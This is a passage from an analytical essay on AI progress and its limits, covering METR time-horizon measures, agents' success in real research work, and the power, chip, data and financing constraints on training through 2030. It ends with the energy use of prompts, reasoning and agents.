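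So there is no sign of a slowdown on this measure, but it is unclear how much a point is worth. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each additional point takes more compute than the last. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that task length grows sevenfold each year.

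METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to how long the task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which a model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

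In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Naam puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from this spring, at 4 hours under the stricter standard of 80% success.

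These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

The doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that's right, the earlier part of METR's curve overstates how much the models improved, and the more recent progress is more impressive.

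A bigger problem is the choice of success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR's original curve had a 50% horizon five times as long as the 80% horizon. Extrapolating that curve to 99%, which is probably crude, gives a horizon about 1/200 as long as the one at 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of about two and a half hours at 80% and three or four minutes at 99%. The horizon may still double on schedule at every success rate, but a user who needs 99% starts from a few minutes.

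The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks, and METR's are self-contained and come with clear instructions. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background, rather than for someone who knows the project. Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's 2026 note on the measure's limits puts them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but METR itself had described messiness as a systematic difference between its tasks and real work.

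METR has since tried to close this gap by using much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

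### The same models in real work

Naam argues that benchmarks are now badly misleading about what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have each published AI agents' success rates on research tasks from the company's own staff. From these he calculates an "80% horizon", the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. It is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's horizons using the Epoch index gives a figure 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

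In an earlier essay, Naam wrote that OpenAI was using 124 times as many tokens per researcher but running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Those returns are far from proportional, although researchers produce more than experiments, and one good experiment can be worth many bad ones.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean an employer can leave a model unsupervised for that long. But his factor of 33 probably overstates the difference. As he acknowledges, an expert who knows the field may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the professionals METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how long its own experienced researchers would take, that difference in speed alone could reduce the factor to about three.

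The length of task that agents can handle also depends on the choice of an 80% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the agents' success rate in October at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They therefore have an even chance of success on tasks of roughly two hours, compared with an 80% chance on tasks of 16 minutes. Success seems to fall slowly with length because it depends so heavily on the kind of work that agents can fail at a short task of one kind and finish a long task of another. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

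The same data show faster improvement than Naam's 80% figures suggest. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is roughly in line with METR's trend. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the progress if staff now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

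Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished Naam's earlier essay, replied that he wasn't sure how much such arguments matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily and impressively. That's a fair point about where things are heading, but it doesn't help a manager decide what to delegate this month.

The strongest evidence against Naam comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent some weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks (plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, AI is already very useful for at least one kind of work. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind this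 estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

### Choosing a measure

Loss is useful to a developer comparing two ways of training a model, as long as the test text resembles what the model will be used for. It changes smoothly and takes little computation to measure. The Epoch index is useful for comparing general models across several years. A hospital or a bank can't use either measure to determine whether the next model is worth buying.

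For a fixed, easy-to-check job such as sorting invoices, the right measure is the success rate. It cannot exceed 100%, so a larger model's advantage will shrink and a cheaper model will eventually be good enough. The exception is when each mistake is expensive. The buyer should then count errors instead of looking at the percentage, because going from 99% to 99.5% on a million invoices removes 5,000 errors.

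Someone who wants to delegate long tasks should look at how long a task a model can complete at a success rate that suits the consequences of failure. A 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is reasonable for a programmer whose automatic tests catch bad code in seconds. It's nearly useless where nobody will check the result, and checking often takes the most effort. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

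In a contest, such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does, success depends on strength relative to the opponent, so even a tiny lead can justify a much larger model. But society may benefit little if both sides simply spend more.

A company deciding what to pay for a larger model would do best to record, as OpenAI does, how often agents succeed at each kind of task in its own work. It should also count the time its staff spend checking and repairing the results. Today's agents may be nearly good enough for work resembling the monitoring of training runs, but a firm whose work is closer to writing serving code still has much to gain from the next model.

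## Can money, chips, power and data keep up?

The supply of power, chips and data can probably support larger training runs until about 2030. After that, one run would need so many of the world's new AI chips that its growth would have to slow to the pace of the chip industry. Investors could bring the slowdown forward by refusing to pay. As of November 2026, Epoch AI gives these growth rates:

| | Growth per year |
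|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024), the best-known attempt to find the limits of scaling, estimates how large a training run each input would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 |
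|---|---|
| Power, at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency (unavoidable delays in the computation) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. It is also roughly the level training compute would reach if it kept growing fourfold a year, the rate at the time. The figure is a middle estimate, since the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below it. It reflects only what is technically possible, and the analysis mostly left aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

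### Power

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected its power needs to grow much less. By 2030, chips should do four times as much arithmetic per watt, and a less precise number format should double that. Runs should also last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more time. Dividing 5,000 by these factors gives roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts, which is enough for about six million American homes.

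The supply estimate starts with the capacity of data centres in the United States, which was about 40 gigawatts in 2024. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which other uses would take 60 and AI would get 30. If the largest AI company got a third of that 30 and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. That is enough, with little to spare, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 2 to 45 gigawatts. The company would probably have to split the run between sites, because Epoch AI expected single sites to have only 1 to 5 gigawatts. This should be workable, since the sites need to exchange results only once per batch of training data.

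The build-out has so far gone faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The 2024 estimate implied about 10 gigawatts for the largest company in 2030, so if OpenAI meets its forecast, it will reach that level three years early. This is conceivable, as Epoch AI finds that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

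Electricity is affordable compared with chips. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that by 2030, powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves, even if AI developers had to pay for all the new power plants. The grid is a harder problem than the cost of power, because gas and solar plants take under two years to build but transmission lines take about ten, and new American power plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection.

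Voters may now be an obstacle too. American voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 2024 analysis considered political resistance to power plants and transmission lines, but its forecasts relied on utilities' growth plans, which tougher rules on data centres could disrupt.

### Chips

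A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s, or fewer, more powerful chips with the same total computing power. Epoch AI projected that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million, after setting aside chips for rival companies and for answering users. The main uncertainty was how fast manufacturers could expand the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins this memory to processors.

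Those were indeed the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory's share of an AI chip's component costs has also risen, from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Even so, the supply of chips now looks sufficient for a run of that size. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending on chips then stays flat, so that sales rise only with performance per dollar, the world would still have around 450 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The run would need less than 5% of them.

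Continuing to grow fivefold a year is much harder than reaching a particular size once. If one run's compute grows fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. Starting from an assumed share of 2%, after $t$ years it is

$$s(t) = 2\% \times \left(\frac{5}{2.5}\right)^t = 2\% \times 2^t$$

| Years from now | Share of new capacity |
|---|---|
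| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 6 | 128%, which is impossible |

After three years and four months, the run needs more than 20% of the world's new chips, the share that Epoch AI thought one company might get. It would need all of them after about five and a half years. Halving the starting share delays both points by only one year. Including chips from earlier years delays them by about nine months, since the total stock is about 1.7 times the latest year's additions if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

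Longer training runs also help for a while. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, so the number of chips needed has grown more slowly than the total compute. But there is little point in training for more than about nine months, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, a fivefold increase in total compute would require five times as much computing power.

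Nobody outside the companies knows how close today's runs are to these limits. There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch AI says its data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, a frontier run in spring 2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than 25 times what most of the 2026 Claude models took, by McCandlish's account. Final training runs may therefore have fallen well behind the trend while companies use their computing power for other work.

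A company's total computing power may be the better measure to watch. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI's total had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled each year. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and both totals keep growing at those rates, their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

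At that point their growth would have to slow to the industry's pace, or the industry would have to speed up. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Sustaining fourfold growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. But it does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending would still add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

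### Time

Buying more chips cannot remove every delay in training. Chips process the data in each batch together, but the batch must pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer adds a small delay, known as latency. Larger batches save time, but beyond a certain size they improve the model very little. Assuming a latency of 120 millionths of a second per layer, batches of 60 million tokens and nine months of training, Epoch AI calculated that the largest possible model would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Slower connections between servers could reduce this compute limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is still 15 times the compute of the run expected for 2030, so latency is unlikely to constrain training this decade.

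Construction may matter sooner. In an analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait before it can use its investment:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
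| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because they want to see what each step earns before committing to the next. Longer waits therefore slow growth. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as recent trends suggest.

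Experience since then has been mixed. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's investment in compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute is now set to triple in 2026. Meta's Hyperion data centre also seems to be ahead of the schedule in that analysis, which had a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts arriving in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million for the largest known site today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. However, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Hyperion is the next site to break the record by a wide margin, the next doubling will take at least a year, as one would expect if larger projects take longer.

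### Text

Epoch AI estimates that the web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion counting only existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion including private data. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek has since used 33 trillion to train V4-Pro.

To find out how far 500 trillion tokens would go, take Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is then $D/20$, and the usual rule for training compute becomes

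$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^2$$

Setting $D$ to the web's 500 trillion tokens gives about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that training compute growing fourfold a year would reach this limit in about five years. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, so the web's text would fall short by more than a third.

Text could run out earlier if developers keep favouring small models trained for longer. V4-Pro used about 670 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training. Developers could then switch back to larger models, which make better use of scarce text but cost more to run.

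The easiest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Doubling the supply of text would allow four times the compute, enough for the 2030 run, but a second pass over existing text would achieve less because a repeated page improves a model less than a new one. After many passes, the model mostly memorises the text. Epoch AI uses ten passes to illustrate its most optimistic case, which suggests how far repetition might stretch the supply but isn't evidence that the tenth pass helps much.

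Images and video could roughly double the supply of training data. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counts each image or second as 22 tokens, for a total of about 400 trillion. Together with the text, that is just enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 22-token figure assumes much more efficient encoding than in models such as Chameleon-34B, which used 1,024 tokens per image. It is also unclear how much a language model gains from pictures. Combining speech with text has improved some models, but little research has tested whether learning carries over from one medium to another. Transcribing speech is more likely to help because it produces ordinary text.

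The third remedy is synthetic data, which existing models generate. It works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In programming, for example, a model can write many solutions and its developer can keep those that pass tests. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level purely from games against itself. Meta used synthetic data to improve Llama 3.1's use of software tools and its command of different languages.

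Epoch AI estimates that generating a whole training set with AI models might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. That would be acceptable for an unlimited supply of data. But models trained too heavily on other models' output may stagnate or get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Filtering out bad text should help, but only as far as the filter can recognise it. METR found that current models are weak where work calls for judgment, so human writing would be hardest to replace in those subjects. Epoch AI thought synthetic data would probably help but left it out of its estimate for 2030, since nobody had shown that it worked for pre-training a frontier model.

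A shortage of text would not stop progress at once, since larger models could still learn more from the same text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data adds 0.067 to a model's loss at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and 0.008 at 500 trillion, where it would account for little of the remaining loss. The second figure deserves only modest confidence because it extrapolates the formula to a dataset more than 300 times the size of Chinchilla's. The formula also treats all tokens alike, but copyright disputes may make some of the best text, such as books and newspapers, harder to get.

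### Money

If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $300 million now would cost $45 billion in four years. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so the 6 gigawatts for the 2030 run would cost about $230 billion. A company could use the data centres for other work before and after the run, but it would have to raise the money before building them.

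The most reliable figures on whether customers can pay for this come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). This was 55% of revenue, down from 201%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The net loss of $80.7 billion reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) is misleading because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, which arose mainly because the company's rising value increased its obligations to investors on paper. Its operating loss was $693 million.

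OpenAI's finances are less certain. *The Information*, citing a person familiar with the matter, put its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion (cited in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026), while the *Financial Times* put it at $13.5 billion (cited in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
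| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion (press reports of a presentation to investors) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) or $13.5 billion |
| Spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion in the quarter (Epoch AI) | About $50 billion committed for all of 2026 |

Anthropic therefore spent a little under 60% of its third-quarter revenue on compute. OpenAI appears to be spending more on compute than it earns. *The Information*'s unnamed sources say OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. That is less than the $50 billion for compute given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* (2026). The sources also expect OpenAI to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion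 in 2026* (2026).

Revenue growth is the best argument that scaling can continue. In Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the two companies' combined annualised revenue rises from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Growth has since slowed. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 50% in the third quarter, compared with 140% in an earlier quarter. But 50% a quarter is still about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If both rates held, compute would take up a shrinking share of Anthropic's revenue. The danger is that revenue growth keeps slowing after the companies have committed to the spending, for example if customers switch to cheaper models.

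Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, by a *New York Times* tally that includes conditional deals. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI told investors in February that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and a presentation in July raised this to $856 billion.

So far, companies have found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of it pays for computing systems that Anthropic leases, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom's promise covers, and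 8.5% on the part that is not covered and is repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

That was a reasonable conclusion in August 2026, but the guarantees come from companies whose finances also depend partly on AI. If demand fell, Anthropic's ability to pay and Broadcom's ability to cover its payments could weaken together. The large cloud companies also have less cash to spare. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

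Investors then became much more nervous. *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (AP, 2026) describes heavy losses on 5 November among companies tied to building AI data centres. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the Nasdaq index by 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). There are also signs that demand for chips is weakening. The price of renting them had risen by about 30% earlier in the year, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

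A fall in share prices makes new data centres more expensive to finance, but it doesn't cancel those already funded, and six weeks is a short time to judge investments meant to last a decade. If investors stopped increasing their spending, compute could still grow by 49% a year as chip performance per dollar improved. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the recent pace.

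## What does the growth cost the environment?

An ordinary chatbot question uses very little energy, and data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. But their electricity use is growing several times faster than the world total, and AI is a major reason. Training, reasoning and agents use far more energy than the simple questions that most published figures describe.

### All data centres together

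Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, reported in NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh and projects 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. A year earlier, the IEA had projected about 945 TWh for 2030. The forecast hardly changed because shortages of chips and grid equipment offset the boom in investment, though the agency thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it projects.

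These totals include everything that data centres do, from email to video. The IEA finds that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and expects their use to triple by 2030. All data centres combined used 70 TWh more in 2025. If the others did not cut their use, the AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh. Since that was a 50% increase, they reached at most 210 TWh, or roughly 43% of the total. AI's own share could differ somewhat, because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

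The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of global electricity-sector emissions by then. That share is modest, but it doesn't measure the effects on places near data centres, and nearly half of American capacity is in five regional clusters. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data centre. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. More companies are turning to on-site gas generators because they can't get a grid connection quickly, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of them by 2030.

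### One question to a chatbot

The most detailed figures from a developer come from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the machines that serve the company's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025:

| | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
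| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

A television uses as much energy in about nine seconds. A narrower study that counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The measurement excludes training, the user's device and its internet connection to the data centre.

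Mistral, a French developer, published a study of its Large 2 model in the same year, with the French environmental agency and a consultancy. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives the effects of a 400-token reply, roughly a page of text, but no energy figure:

| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, as CO₂ equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
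| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, partly because the companies count emissions from electricity differently. Google subtracts the clean energy it buys, which lowers its emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, while Mistral uses the emissions of the local grid. By Mistral's method, Google's prompt would emit about 0.09 g, three times the published figure but still a twelfth of Mistral's. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the length of the replies, the grids and the way each company counts emissions from hardware manufacturing. Mistral had to approximate its manufacturing emissions because nobody has published a reliable inventory for AI chips.

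Google counts only the water that its data centres consume for cooling. Researchers object that the true amount is far higher if the water used by power plants is included (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*).

Other energy estimates for a simple question are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining what it covered. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites a median of 0.31 Wh for models served at large scale. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy spent developing the model. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that the companies' disclosures use different boundaries and workloads. He describes a 2026 Microsoft paper that instead estimates energy use from hardware power, token generation speed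 and the number of users served at once. Such details matter a great deal, since two methods gave results for the same Llama model that differed by a factor of six.

### Reasoning and agents

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran the same models with and without reasoning on the same hardware. Across 44 pairs, reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, found that reasoning models used 1.7 to 14.3 times as much energy, but it compared different models of roughly similar size, so reasoning wasn't the only difference.

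Long prompts use more energy. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh, about 140 times Google's median, for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input, 1,500 of output and a high reasoning setting.

Agents call a model repeatedly, and each call includes more of what came before. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates that an agent prompt uses around 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The central figure is enough to run a television for an hour and a half. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured energy use directly in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, giving 50 programming tasks to an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Each task used about 830 Wh (2,989 kilojoules).

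A large provider would probably need much less energy to run the same model, because this server handled one task at a time and stood partly idle while the agent ran tests. Per token of output, the server used 63 times as much energy running the agent as it did answering many users at once. However, many published measurements are too low because they cover only the graphics chips, which accounted for 55% to 59% of this server's power.

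*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests measuring energy per successful task, because failed attempts use energy too. An agent that succeeds half the time uses twice as much energy per completed task as per attempt.

### A billion questions a day

Suppose that people send a billion prompts a day, each using Google's 0.24 Wh. The average power is

$$\frac{10^9 \times 0.24\ \text{Wh}}{24\ \text{h}} = 10^7\ \text{W} = 10\ \text{megawatts}$$

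The first phase of a new Meta data centre, due to open by early 2028, will have a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, and these prompts would need 0.6% of that. Heavier use changes the picture completely:

| A billion a day of | Energy each | Average power | Share of Meta's 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompts | 0.24 Wh | 10 MW | 0.6% |
| Free chatbot messages, including development | 0.6 Wh | 25 MW | 1.5% |
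| Long GPT-5 reasoning prompts | 33.8 Wh | 1,400 MW | 83% |
| Agent prompts | 150 Wh | 6,250 MW | 370% |

The 10 megawatts is an underestimate even for Gemini, because multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. If 1% of the billion prompts went to agents at 150 Wh each, those prompts would need about 63 megawatts, six times as much as the other 99%.

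Carbon is even less certain. A billion prompts a day would emit 30 tonnes by Google's figure and 1,140 tonnes by Mistral's.

### Training and development

Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, at least a thousand times the 10 megawatts needed for a billion simple prompts. Typical chatbot questions therefore can't explain much of AI's electricity use. The rest must include agents, image and video generation, and the development of new models, but nobody outside the companies can say what share each uses.

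Published figures for how AI's resource use divides between training and use (inference) are old and inconsistent. In the figures collected by *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), Amazon's cloud business attributed 80% to 90% of its demand for machine-learning computation to inference, Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy, and Meta attributed a third of its machine-learning carbon footprint. However, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) cites Meta as giving inference 70% of its AI power capacity. Meta's carbon footprint also included data storage, which may explain part of the difference. Most of these figures date from before the chatbot boom, when inference often meant choosing advertisements.

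Using a popular model soon consumes more energy and emits more carbon than training it did. Luccioni and colleagues calculated that training and fine-tuning BLOOMz-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as answering 593 million queries. A model that receives a billion queries a day would reach that number in less than a day. Mistral's model was much larger. By January 2025, its training and 18 months of use had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At 1.14 g per reply, about 18 billion replies would emit the same amount, which would take 18 days at a billion replies a day.

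Such comparisons understate the environmental impact of developing models, because final training runs are only a small part of development. Ostrovsky reports that they took less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company adds to this impact each time it develops a replacement model, however many questions each model answers.

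### General models and task-specific ones

*Power Hungry Processing* is best known for comparing the energy use of task-specific and general-purpose models. Sasha Luccioni, who also co-wrote the critique of bigger-is-better AI with Varoquaux and Whittaker, tested 88 models with her colleagues on ten tasks. Eighty were popular models built for one of the tasks, and eight were general-purpose. Each model answered 1,000 queries from each dataset, ten times, on the same kind of chip.

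Energy use varied greatly by task. Classifying a text, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, took an average of 2 Wh per 1,000 queries, while generating text took 47 Wh and generating images took 2,907 Wh.

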